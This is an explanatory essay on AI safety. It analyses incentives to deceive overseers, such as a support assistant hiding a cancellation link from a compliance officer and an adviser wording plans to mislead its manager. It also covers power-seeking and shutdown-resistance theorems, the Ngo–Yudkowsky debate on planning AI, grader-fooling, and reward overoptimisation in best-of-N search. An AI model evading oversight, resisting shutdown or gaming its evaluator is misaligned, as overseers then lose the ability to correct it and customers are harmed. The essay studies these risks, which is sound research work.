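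For the cancellation emails, a similar design would predict whether a customer who had seen the link and understood the terms would choose to stay. The score would still depend on a prediction about the customer, but hiding the link wouldn't raise it, because the prediction assumes that the customer has seen the link. The assistant could have other incentives, such as to misstate the terms, if the prediction let the reply affect what the customer understood.

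### Answers that change the result

A system that only answers questions can also have a path through the world. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, consider one that earns a reward if its answer turns out to be correct. Suppose investors ask it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and it says yes. If they trust the system, they may pull their money out and cause the bankruptcy. The answer affects the world, the world decides whether the answer was right, and the system's reward depends on that:

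$$\text{answer} \to \text{world} \to \text{reward}.$$

The system could be an output search over possible answers, with no model of investors. If its engineers keep training it on the rewards, they will reinforce any tendency to give self-fulfilling answers.

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, the toss of a biased coin determines whether people read the answer. If it lands heads, they read it, and the reward is zero whether or not the answer is right. If it lands tails, nobody reads it, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. In both cases, the answer cannot affect the reward by influencing the world.

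This method limits the system to learning from questions where nobody used its answer. It also needs questions whose correct answers become known later, such as next week's share price, so it wouldn't help much with a request for a business plan.

### Who appears in the world model

A Go program's world model contains only board positions, so no path in its diagram can pass through an overseer, however many positions the program searches.

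The cancellation assistant's world model could be wider. Suppose the company appoints a compliance officer who reads a sample of replies and sends the link to any customer who didn't get it. If the world model leaves her out, the planner hides the link and she corrects it. If the model includes her, the diagram gains a path:

$$\text{reply} \to \text{officer notices} \to \text{customer gets link} \to \text{customer's choice} \to \text{score}.$$

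The planner can now score higher with a reply that hides the link in a way she is unlikely to notice. A more accurate world model has given it an incentive to evade oversight, although its scoring rule and search budget have not changed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had a path of this kind, because they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions.

Engineers can't count on leaving the overseer out. A general language model already knows roughly what compliance officers do. A system that learns by trial and error from real results may not need that knowledge, since training strengthens any behavior that raises the score. The diagram for such training therefore has to show the real environment, including the officer.

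The direction of the arrows around an overseer also matters. Everitt and colleagues note in *Agent Incentives* that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. This requires a path from the button to the decision. The danger comes from a path in the other direction, where the decision affects the button and the button's state affects the score. A system with both paths might respond when someone presses the button and also try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

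The diagrams have limits that matter for comparing risks. They don't show how strong an incentive is, so a path that adds one customer in a million looks the same as one that doubles sales. Drawing a diagram also requires knowing the causal structure, and a fixed diagram is poorly suited to a structure that changes. The theorem covers a single decision. It can apply to an agent that acts many times if the agent's choice of a whole policy is treated as that decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which step in the agent's work influences the world.

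### Why many goals favour staying on

A diagram starts from one score, but other researchers have studied what most possible scores have in common. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that neither made much explicit use of the concept of power, which many later writers made central to the argument.

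In a toy example, a system can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose any of three others. Only the reward of the final state counts. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is optimal in 1/4 of cases and staying on in 3/4. Staying on is optimal more often because it gives the system access to more end states, even though staying on is not itself rewarded.

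*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind that don't require random rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four end states. The largest reward falls on shutdown in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, which is again 3/4.

The proof swaps the reward of shutdown with the reward of one end state that can be reached by staying on. The swap turns every assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best end state into one that makes the chosen state the best. Staying on is therefore optimal in at least as many assignments as shutdown, and in strictly more because either of the two remaining end states can also be the best.

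The same researchers define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state $s$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, they write

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R$ is the largest total reward the system can expect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of $s$ itself, because the system is already there, and averages over many reward functions. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of the reward for a single step. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the system values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. In the toy case, its power is 1/2 after shutdown, which is the average of one draw, and 3/4 at the junction, which is the average of the best of three draws.

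Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man would run into a ghost by going left, that move leads only to a single "game over" state, while other directions can still lead to thousands of end states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's own scoring.

### The same commands scored three ways

Fixed-length text has no such imbalance. Suppose a program writes exactly three tokens from a vocabulary of ten. There are 1,000 possible texts, and 100 begin with each token. If each text's score is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every token has a one-in-ten chance of beginning the best text. Unlike shutdown, no first token reduces what the program can write next.

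If the program may stop early, stopping at once works like shutdown. It leads only to the empty text, whereas writing something can lead to any of 1,110 others, so most scores would favour writing. This meets the formal definition of power-seeking, but the only power involved is the freedom to write a longer text.

In a slightly larger example, the text controls a machine. A program writes a first command that either leaves the machine on or shuts it down, then ten more commands that each read "left" or "right". While the machine is on, each of these commands lights the lamp on that side. After shutdown, they do nothing and both lamps stay dark. Suppose again that every possibility gets an independent random score.

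| What the score depends on | Possibilities with the machine on | Possibilities after shutdown | How often leaving it on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commands as written | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |
| Which lamp is lit at the end | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The whole history of the lamps | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |

The program chooses among the same 2,048 command sequences each time and could check them all with the same amount of search. But the tendency to keep the machine on ranges from none to near certainty, depending on what the score measures. The tendency appears when the score depends on the lamps, because shutdown makes 1,024 different command sequences lead to the same outcome.

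This is probably the cleanest theoretical support for the view that what a search scores matters more than how much it searches, but that support depends on how one counts scores. Suppose an engineer adds a log of all the commands to the machine's state. The log affects nothing, but every command sequence now leads to a different final state, so random scores over final states no longer favour leaving the machine on. A planner that scores only the last lamp behaves exactly as before. The count has changed because it now includes a vast number of scores that nobody would want to use, since they depend on the contents of the log.

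Text scorers have the reverse problem. The 50% in the table is an average over arbitrary scores for command sequences, and real scorers are far from arbitrary. A search using a text scorer that penalizes the word "shutdown" would leave the machine on every time. Drawing the diagram from a particular system's actual score is a better way to assess that system.

### Assumptions and criticisms

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover exactly optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the system. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, so that the options on one side include a copy of those on the other. The strongest results also assume that the system cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. The researchers say that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also don't yet have a formal account of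 when a power-seeking system would take power from others.

How much a system cares about later states makes a large difference. If it cares only about the next state, and the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, it has no tendency to choose the branch with more options. The same is roughly true of a planner that looks only one step ahead. Chess programmers have found that deeper searches beat shallower ones even when the evaluation function assigns random numbers to positions. A move that leads to more possible positions is more likely to lead to one with a very high number, so the program tends to choose moves that keep its pieces mobile. This supports the view that risk depends on how much an AI searches, because the larger search produces a preference for keeping options open that nobody put into the score. But the preference arises only because the score applies to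 predicted positions.

An optimal system doesn't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a place from which the system can reach three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of those three. With evenly spread rewards, the first place has a power of 3/4 and the second has a power of 2/3. But the action that leads to less power is optimal in two cases out of three, because going to the place with more power would be a detour.

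Options also give a system little practical control if it can't find them. Turner and colleagues describe a fork with two easily reached end states on one side and three end states on the other. On the side with three, almost every action leads to the same end state, and each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. A system therefore has more practical control on the side with two end states until it finds those actions, after which it has more on the side with three. A larger search budget or a better world model can therefore give a system reason to keep options open that it previously couldn't find.

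*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function changes which outcome the system picks. In the toy case, a weak planner might compare only two of the four end states, chosen at random, and pick the better one. It would still be shut down in only a quarter of the reward assignments, because swapping two end states' rewards also swaps how often it picks them. The paper shows that any decision rule determined by the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. Retargetability therefore covers much more than perfect planners, but it is still a condition on how a system chooses outcomes.

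The best-known objection is that nobody picks reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The designers' efforts could make an incentive to seek power either more or less likely. A careful designer might reward the assistant for shutting down on request, but a business goal such as keeping customers is usually easier to meet with the assistant running.

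Another objection is that using rewards to adjust a network's weights doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward as a goal. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may therefore describe a system that training never produces. This objection is weaker against a program that explicitly searches for the highest predicted score, such as MuZero, because the program uses that score to choose its actions.

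The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what this family of theorems implies about the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. As the title makes clear, he thinks people have read too much into them. The toy case shows how large the gap is between the theorems and such a threat. Staying on was optimal in 3/4 of cases, but this assumed that staying on was an available option. The result doesn't establish whether a real system could stop its operators from switching it off, or what harm it would do by trying.

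### Budget and score in one model

One simple calculation can include both the budget and the score. Suppose 1% of the replies the cancellation assistant might generate would weaken oversight, for instance by persuading the compliance officer to stop checking. This number and those that follow are illustrative.

If the score ranks such replies above all others, best-of-N picks one whenever at least one appears among its $N$ candidates, which happens with probability

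$$1 - 0.99^N.$$

If the score is unrelated to this property, the winning reply is no more likely to have it than any other candidate, so the probability stays at 1%. If replies with the property tend to score higher in only one situation in ten, and the score is unrelated to it in the rest, the probability is a weighted average of 1% and the probability when such replies always tend to score higher.

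| Candidates | Score always favours them | Score favours them in one situation in ten | Score is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 7% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 11% | 1% |

The scorer doesn't affect the risk when there is only one candidate to choose from, and the budget doesn't affect it when the scorer is indifferent. Otherwise, the score sets the maximum risk, and the budget determines how close the search gets to it. In the middle column, no budget can push the probability above 10.9%. More search can also make a system safer. If the score ranks the replies that weaken oversight last, the assistant sends one only when every candidate weakens oversight. With only two candidates, this happens once in 10,000 cases.

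The model treats candidates as independent samples, and its assumption that 1% of replies weaken oversight matters as much as any other. If only one reply in a million did so, a search that always favoured such replies would pick one about 0.05% of the time with 500 candidates, and would need roughly 690,000 for an even chance. Beam search or tree search can find such rare replies with far fewer candidates if the score also favours their beginnings, so the number of candidates means little unless one also knows the search method.

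The calculation doesn't require the scorer to predict anything. A flawed text scorer could give the highest marks to very confident replies, and the most confident ones might include a line telling staff that the case needs no review. The search would pick replies with that line exactly as often as a planner that favoured them for their consequences, which is 63% of the time with 100 candidates. If the only measure of risk is how often the assistant sends such replies, the two systems are equally risky.

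The text scorer and the planner would respond differently if the compliance officer started to check every case, whatever the reply said about reviews. The text scorer would keep favouring the same line, which would now do no harm, while a planner with an up-to-date world model would favour whichever reply was most likely to get past the new check.

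## Is an AI that only states plans safer than one that carries them out?

Suppose the company that wants to keep its customers replaces its support assistant with an adviser. The adviser uses the same world model but can't send anything to customers. It writes a plan, and a manager decides whether to carry it out. How much the manager's veto helps depends on how the adviser picks its plan and whether the manager can tell a good plan from a bad one.

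In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI of this kind in two online chats. Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought people might build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought people who expect this don't see how much the two abilities have in common. He asked readers not to describe anything in the conversation as his main argument, since he had chosen his replies to suit Ngo's questions.

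### Solving problems and achieving outcomes

Ngo suggested that some research is less dangerous because it consists of solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI brings about outcomes, whatever the programmers call the task. In his view, an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it takes a powerful mind and the solution puts dangerous strategies within easy reach.

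Every output has effects, but as the causal diagrams showed, an effect creates an incentive only if it influences the system's score. So this reply doesn't establish that a question-answering AI would steer anyone.

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about AI that does mathematics. Ngo imagined an AI that proves theorems far better than any human and has no goals concerning the real world. Yudkowsky thought this might be much easier to build safely than most alternatives. He was looking for something an AI could do to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He said he would turn to theorem-proving at once if a machine-readable proof could achieve that, but he knew of no such proof.

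He gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge the results. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which means searching for set-ups with particular consequences. He thought an AI that only analysed data, without influencing how it was collected, might fall somewhere in between. This ranking depends on what the AI searches over, because a proof search scores a text by formal rules, while a search for an experiment scores predicted states of the world.

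Yudkowsky expected an AI trained to do science to become good at manipulating people too, much as an AI that has only driven red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones. Ngo answered that humans are a misleading example of how these skills develop together. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science, whereas engineers can train a network mostly on science. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model that could reason a little but showed few signs of pursuing goals.

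Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's lack of goals to its reliance on shallow patterns. He also said that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as they could with MuZero, and that he expected a lethal AI to have some dial people could turn up to make it more dangerous. Language models now have such dials, since operators can let them write longer reasoning or sample more answers.

### Showing a plan to a person

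In the second chat, Ngo asked about an AI that writes its plans down for humans to look at, and Yudkowsky asked how it would select them. If an AI designs molecular machines, it could send the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, or a person could read them and retype them into an email. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the two, because retyping a sequence doesn't change what it does.

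Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would also object to the training, because an AI rewarded for plans that people like the look of may learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that choosing plans for approval still means choosing them for an outcome, a person pressing "approve". But he said that even without this problem, the plans would be routes to high-scoring outcomes. He compared a strong planner to a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its output will kill its programmers if that would lead to more paperclips. He wanted Ngo to see that "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough.

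The adviser in the subscription company can choose plans by two different scores. It can predict what will happen if the manager carries out the plan, or what will happen if it shows the manager the plan. Suppose the customer stays with probability 0.60 if the manager does nothing. If a plan would raise this to $v$ and the manager approves it with probability $q$, then showing it gives

$$q\,v + (1-q) \times 0.60.$$

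| Plan as written | Customer stays if the manager carries it out | Manager approves | Customer stays if the adviser shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a discount | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Hide the cancellation link | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| "Simplify the email", which removes the link | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

An adviser that scores plans as if the manager had already agreed has no reason to prefer the vague wording. It may openly propose hiding the link, and the manager will probably refuse. An adviser that scores the effect of showing the plan will choose the vague wording, because its predictions include the manager's reaction. It therefore has an incentive to mislead the manager even though, like the first adviser, it cannot act.

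In his summary of the chat, Ngo similarly contrasted an AI that works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation with one that chooses its words as a means to its own goals. Other researchers have imagined a stricter version, an AI that looks for an answer in its world model and never models the effects of giving it. Such an AI couldn't plan a deception, because that requires predicting how someone will react. Nobody has established how to build one, and people who reward its answers could still accidentally reinforce misleading ones.

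Yudkowsky granted that a planner for hypothetical situations would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but doubted that training would reliably produce one. A plan that would kill its readers in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. If someone described the real world to the planner as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous system without any internal change. Nate Soares, who moderated the chats, pointed out that writing a plan differs from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that one line of code would remove the difference, much as Tallinn had said of Karnofsky's tool.

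Ngo then asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI is designing molecular machines, 1% of its time is enough to work out how to kill its operators. He also didn't think that allowing only short, high-level plans would help. He thought the danger came from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan, and a program can safely print "go save the world" because finding that plan took no work.

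Ngo also suggested, in comments on a follow-up discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky that November, building AI that aims mainly at plans with certain properties, not just certain outcomes. One such property is that people can correct the plan while it is being carried out. The company could have its adviser reject any plan that conceals something from the customer, whatever effect the adviser predicts the plan will have.

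Soares used an analogy to explain why he and Yudkowsky expect it to be difficult to get a plan that reaches a hard goal but that people can still stop. Such a plan has to stay on course when circumstances change, like a laser that refocuses in fog. A person who tries to stop the plan is also a disturbance, so the plan has to correct for nearly every kind of disturbance except that one. They claimed that ordinary training for success is unlikely to produce such a plan, but not that one is impossible.

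If Ngo is right, what an AI is scored on can make a large difference to its safety, even if it is somewhat more capable than people. His view would be weakened if an AI trained only to answer questions began to choose answers for their effect on the reader, even though its training had never rewarded that effect. Researchers could look for this with the swap test.

Yudkowsky's replies give more weight to how hard the task is and how strong a search it takes. He said it would contradict his model of intelligence if problems he thinks require a search for high-scoring outcomes could be solved without one. He also described a cat's hunting reflexes as part of a search for ways to catch mice, because past successes and failures had tuned them. By that standard, the chess network that imitates Stockfish is not a counterexample, because its skill comes from Stockfish's search.

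### Raising the threshold

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate for his newsletter, agreed that plans with very large effects need reasoning about consequences, and that this reasoning is a major source of danger. But he thought an AI that only states plans would need to be more intelligent to cause human extinction than one that carries them out. If people have to carry out the plan, it would have to be complicated enough that they don't realise where it leads.

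His position can be written with three levels of capability. Let $k_{\text{act}}$ be the level at which an AI that executes its own plans could cause a catastrophe, $k_{\text{state}}$ the level at which an AI that only states plans could, and $k_{\text{use}}$ the level at which stated plans would help enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI. Shah's claim is that

$$k_{\text{act}} < k_{\text{state}},$$

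and he saw a reasonable chance that $k_{\text{use}}$ is also below $k_{\text{state}}$. In Shah and Yudkowsky's exchange, Yudkowsky answered that stating plans is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world in human hands. If they are too weak to have any such effect, he said, the AI is strategically no better than a rock. In these terms, he thinks $k_{\text{use}}$ is at least as high as $k_{\text{state}}$. He could therefore accept that stating plans is safer for weaker systems and still think it doesn't help with the problem he cares about.

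Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of safe, useful work. Shah suggested AI assistants that inspect a neural network and describe its parts in words, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky thought such tools would give better evidence that an AI was dangerous but no way to fix it. Shah replied that researchers could train the AI on those inputs. By then they disagreed mostly about how hard alignment is, and much less about whether the assistants were safe.

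Shah at first misread the claim that a plan can itself be dangerous as meaning that any plan capable of producing advanced nanotechnology is dangerous, whoever wrote it. That seemed false to him if the planner had good motives. He asked whether Yudkowsky, if he were more intelligent, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation that left the aliens free to correct it. Yudkowsky said that he could if someone paid him enough, but that he wouldn't want to for aliens whose values he rejected. Shah concluded that the danger lay in a planner with the wrong aims, which could choose a plan that convinces its readers and kills them anyway. Soares agreed that most of the problem would be solved if people had a powerful planner that only produced correctable plans for the goals they gave it. He thought the hard part was aiming the planner, and that merely withholding the power to execute plans does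 "very little (not nothing, but very little)".

Everyone in this exchange, including those who call strong search dangerous, therefore thinks it matters what the planner's score favours. In Shah's view, the amount of search matters too, because a planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one that its readers misjudge.

Researchers could test his position by hiding a harmful step in plans of increasing complexity and recording how often experts find it. If experts often missed the step in plans no more complex than useful work requires, the extra margin would be small. The experiment should also include harmful steps that an AI has chosen because they are hard to notice. Even if experts catch 95% of harmful steps picked at random, an AI that can predict which ones they will miss can choose from the other 5%.

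### Counting the plans that work

One attempt to explain how a plan could be dangerous regardless of who wrote it is *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, in which the forum writer Raemon paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. They imagine asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. Their argument goes like this:

1. Most possible plans for a goal this hard would not work.
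2. Most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and some process that keeps steering towards the goal.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to satisfy many conditions to respect them.
4. A search that ranks plans only by how likely they are to work will therefore probably return one that conflicts with human values.

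None of these steps depends on who will carry out the plan, or on whether the AI wants anything. A careful researcher may not be able to recognise a bad plan, and may have to read an enormous number of plans before reaching a good one. This weakens Raemon's obvious objection that the researcher could read the plans and discard the bad ones. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding perhaps half of them reasonable. But if respecting human values means meeting 20 independent conditions, and half of the working plans meet each one, only about one working plan in a million meets them all.

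The argument assumes that the search draws evenly from all possible plans, which no real planner does. A language model trained on human writing will mostly suggest plans that resemble human ones, such as raising money for a laboratory and running clinical trials. Such plans also involve acquiring resources, but usually in ways that people accept. MuZero's prior also keeps its search close to familiar moves. The argument becomes stronger if a larger search, or training that rewards only success, moves the planner away from familiar plans. The argument therefore implies that the amount of search matters a lot whenever the score measures only success. The argument would be weaker if independent planners produced many workable plans for a very hard goal and most turned out to be harmless.

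Ngo replied by keeping the argument the same and changing the goal.

| Goal | Ngo's verdict on the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers | Probably fails |
| Found a billion-dollar company, cure cancer, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, or solve alignment | Open |
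| Take over the galaxy | Succeeds, for the sake of discussion |

The argument has the same structure for chess, curing cancer and taking over the galaxy, so it needs a further reason to group curing cancer with taking over the galaxy rather than with chess. Ngo granted that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer. But he argued that evolution prepared people badly for many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess, and he saw no reason why less agentic systems couldn't also beat them at curing cancer.

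One commenter answered that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy for computers and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and far from isolated. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave him a number.

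Other commenters showed how much isolation matters by giving the chess AI a wider world model. One imagined an AI that advises a player to ask the opposing grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. The AI has only made a suggestion, and its goal is still to win at chess, but its plan includes blackmail because its predictions include the grandmaster's private life. Ngo accepted that a more agentic system might win more reliably, but argued that a program can play extremely well without being very agentic, so training for chess skill needn't produce such a system.

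This example favours the view that risk depends on what an AI searches, since the same goal becomes more dangerous when the predicted states include people. Difficulty still matters indirectly, because a planner probably can't cure cancer without a broad model of the world. If a system that searched only among proofs began to interfere with people or other computers, that would count against the importance of isolation.

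Another commenter questioned whether anyone can separate stating a plan from carrying it out when a task is long and unpredictable. An AI can't write a complete plan for a chess game, because the plan would need an answer to every possible reply. It can write "play this move, then ask me again", or it can propose building another AI to make decisions along the way. In the first case a person relays each move without necessarily understanding it, and in the second the new AI has to be safe. A manager who asks an AI for one plan a year can study the plan for weeks, but if the AI has to respond to thousands of customers a day, the manager will soon approve its responses without really checking them.

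### Approval as the score

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed changing the score instead of removing the power to act. His approval-directed agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over carefully. If $A(a)$ is that rating for an action $a$, the agent picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[A(a)].$$

The agent may act by itself, but it doesn't need a long-term goal of its own. Any judgement about distant consequences comes from the overseer's rating. In the cancellation example, an overseer who dislikes deception would give a low rating to the reply that hides the link, even though that reply would keep the most customers. The hope is that she would also give low ratings to misleading her or resisting correction, so the agent would have no reason to do either.

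This design's main safeguard is the choice of what the agent scores. The agent scores actions, so the design resembles output search, although the overseer may predict an action's effects when she rates it. If the agent uses a fixed prediction of her considered judgement, influencing the real overseer won't improve its score. If agents that searched harder for approval chose more actions that their overseers regretted once they understood them, that would count against the design.

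Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, expects this of a very capable agent. His objection applies to any design in which one part of a system looks for plans solely to get a high evaluation from another part, the grader. He illustrates it with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care only about plans that she would evaluate as working hard.

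The two children behave alike at first. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve the teacher. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds stranger errors, until a meaningless scribble on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He never has to show her the scribble or interfere with her, because he is maximising the output of his model. A fixed prediction of the overseer therefore removes the incentive to influence the real person, but it doesn't stop the search from finding mistakes in the prediction.

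Choosing the plan with the highest evaluation is subject to the optimizer's curse. If each evaluation is the plan's true value plus an error, the plan with the highest evaluation will tend to have an error in its favour. This error is usually small when someone compares five plans, but a search through every possible plan can reach the one with the largest error.

The objection applies to both output search and state planning, but the errors are in different places.

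| What contains the error | What the search might choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A text scorer | A reply with a phrase that the scorer overrates | The customer gets a bad reply |
| A planner's world model | A reply that the model wrongly predicts will keep the customer | The plan fails |
| A planner's score for predicted states | A reply that breaks the cancellation form, because anyone who hasn't cancelled counts as staying | The plan works, and the customer can't leave |

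The more a system searches, the more likely it is to find each of these errors, and the harm that follows depends partly on what the search scores. A bad reply or a failed plan can do serious damage, but goal-directed risk is clearest in the last row, where the system correctly predicts an unwanted outcome and brings it about because that outcome scores well. An adviser could make the same mistake in a plan it only states, and the manager would then have to notice that the new form doesn't work.

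Turner considers several repairs and doubts that they would be enough. Engineers could make the grader more intelligent along with the planner, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but he argues that this advantage disappears when the planner knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. Accepting any plan that scores above a threshold might let many bad plans through. Sampling from the higher-scoring plans in a set of ordinary ones helps only if most of those are good. Penalising every suspicious plan would eventually require a complete description of what people want, which the grader was supposed to provide.

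He objects to a system that searches very widely and has the evaluation as its only aim. He doesn't object to using a grader during training to teach a system to care about the thing itself rather than the evaluation, and he doesn't think comparing a few plans is disastrous. Best-of-N with a reward model has the same structure as the system he objects to, but on a much smaller scale, so how far his objection applies depends on how many candidates it takes to find a serious error in the reward model.

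A grader that stayed accurate while the planner became more capable and searched more widely would be evidence against Turner's view. Proof checkers are probably the closest example. A bug in one can still let a false proof through, but a proof can't score higher by being persuasive. Turner doesn't expect graders of real-world plans to be as reliable. He thinks a superintelligent planner would find ways to fool them even if the goal were as simple as moving a single strawberry.

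## Does more search make behaviour worse?

If a scorer is imperfect, more search usually improves an answer at first and can then make it worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 with a design that later studies copied. They treated one large reward model as the truth, because people can't judge millions of answers, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then used the smaller models to choose among a language model's answers. As the number of candidates grew, the large model's scores for the chosen answers rose and then fell.

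They related quality to a distance $d$, which measures how far the winning answers depart from what the model normally writes. For best-of-N,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

and a curve of the form $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ fitted the gain in true quality. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the scorer helps at first, and $\beta$ how fast its errors catch up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Quality then peaks at about 43 candidates, but the program would need about 180,000 before the winner was no better than a single random answer. With a scorer like this one, a text search can waste computing for a long time before it does worse than no search at all.

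### When the top score goes to a bad answer

Khalaf and colleagues worked out when such a peak appears. Rank every answer the model might write by its score, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. If $r(u)$ is the true quality at that percentile, best-of-N returns an average quality of

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

A larger $N$ makes the chosen draft more likely to come from the top percentiles. Suppose drafts that score between the 50th and 95th percentiles are good, those below are bad, and those above are bad because they flatter the customer. The chance that the highest-scoring draft is good is then $0.95^N - 0.5^N$, which is 45% with one candidate, 75% with four, 44% with 16 and 4% with 64.

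According to their theorem, as $N$ grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general. If only the drafts scoring between the 50th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.5th are good, the chance of a good winner is 12% with two candidates, 5% with ten, 24% with 100 and under 1% with 1,000. The theorem seems to require that quality change direction at most once as the score rises. That is often a reasonable assumption, but an engineer who has tested a scorer with ten candidates can't be sure how well it will work with 1,000.

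In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the scorer wrong only about the answers it rated highest. Even when the scorer misjudged just the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-N, which does not always pick the top-rated answer, did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. Tuning it required samples of the answers' true quality, or at least of a better judge's ratings.

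Yu and colleagues instead try to recognise the answers that a scorer is likely to misjudge. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so its error $e(x,y)$ serves as a warning. The program then picks the answer with the largest

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, e(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the warning counts. This is a form of pessimism, because an answer loses points whenever the scorer has little experience of anything like it. The table gives accuracy at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

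| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

For one arithmetic problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues had trained the warning network only on arithmetic. On the mixed reasoning tasks, the reward model was so unreliable that the program did best by choosing the most typical-looking answer without using the reward model's scores. That works if typical answers tend to be right, but it would not help against a mistake that the language model makes routinely.

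### A safety filter before the scorer

A company might hope to prevent the worst results by filtering out unsafe answers before ranking the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) tested this with 714 prompts from collections designed to provoke harmful answers, sampling 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama Guard, a safety model, removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and Beaver, a reward model, ranked the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the top-ranked answer was safe.

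With one candidate, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe, compared with 13.4% of the winning answers with 256 candidates. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same candidates and filter, the share of unsafe winners fell to 6.8%.

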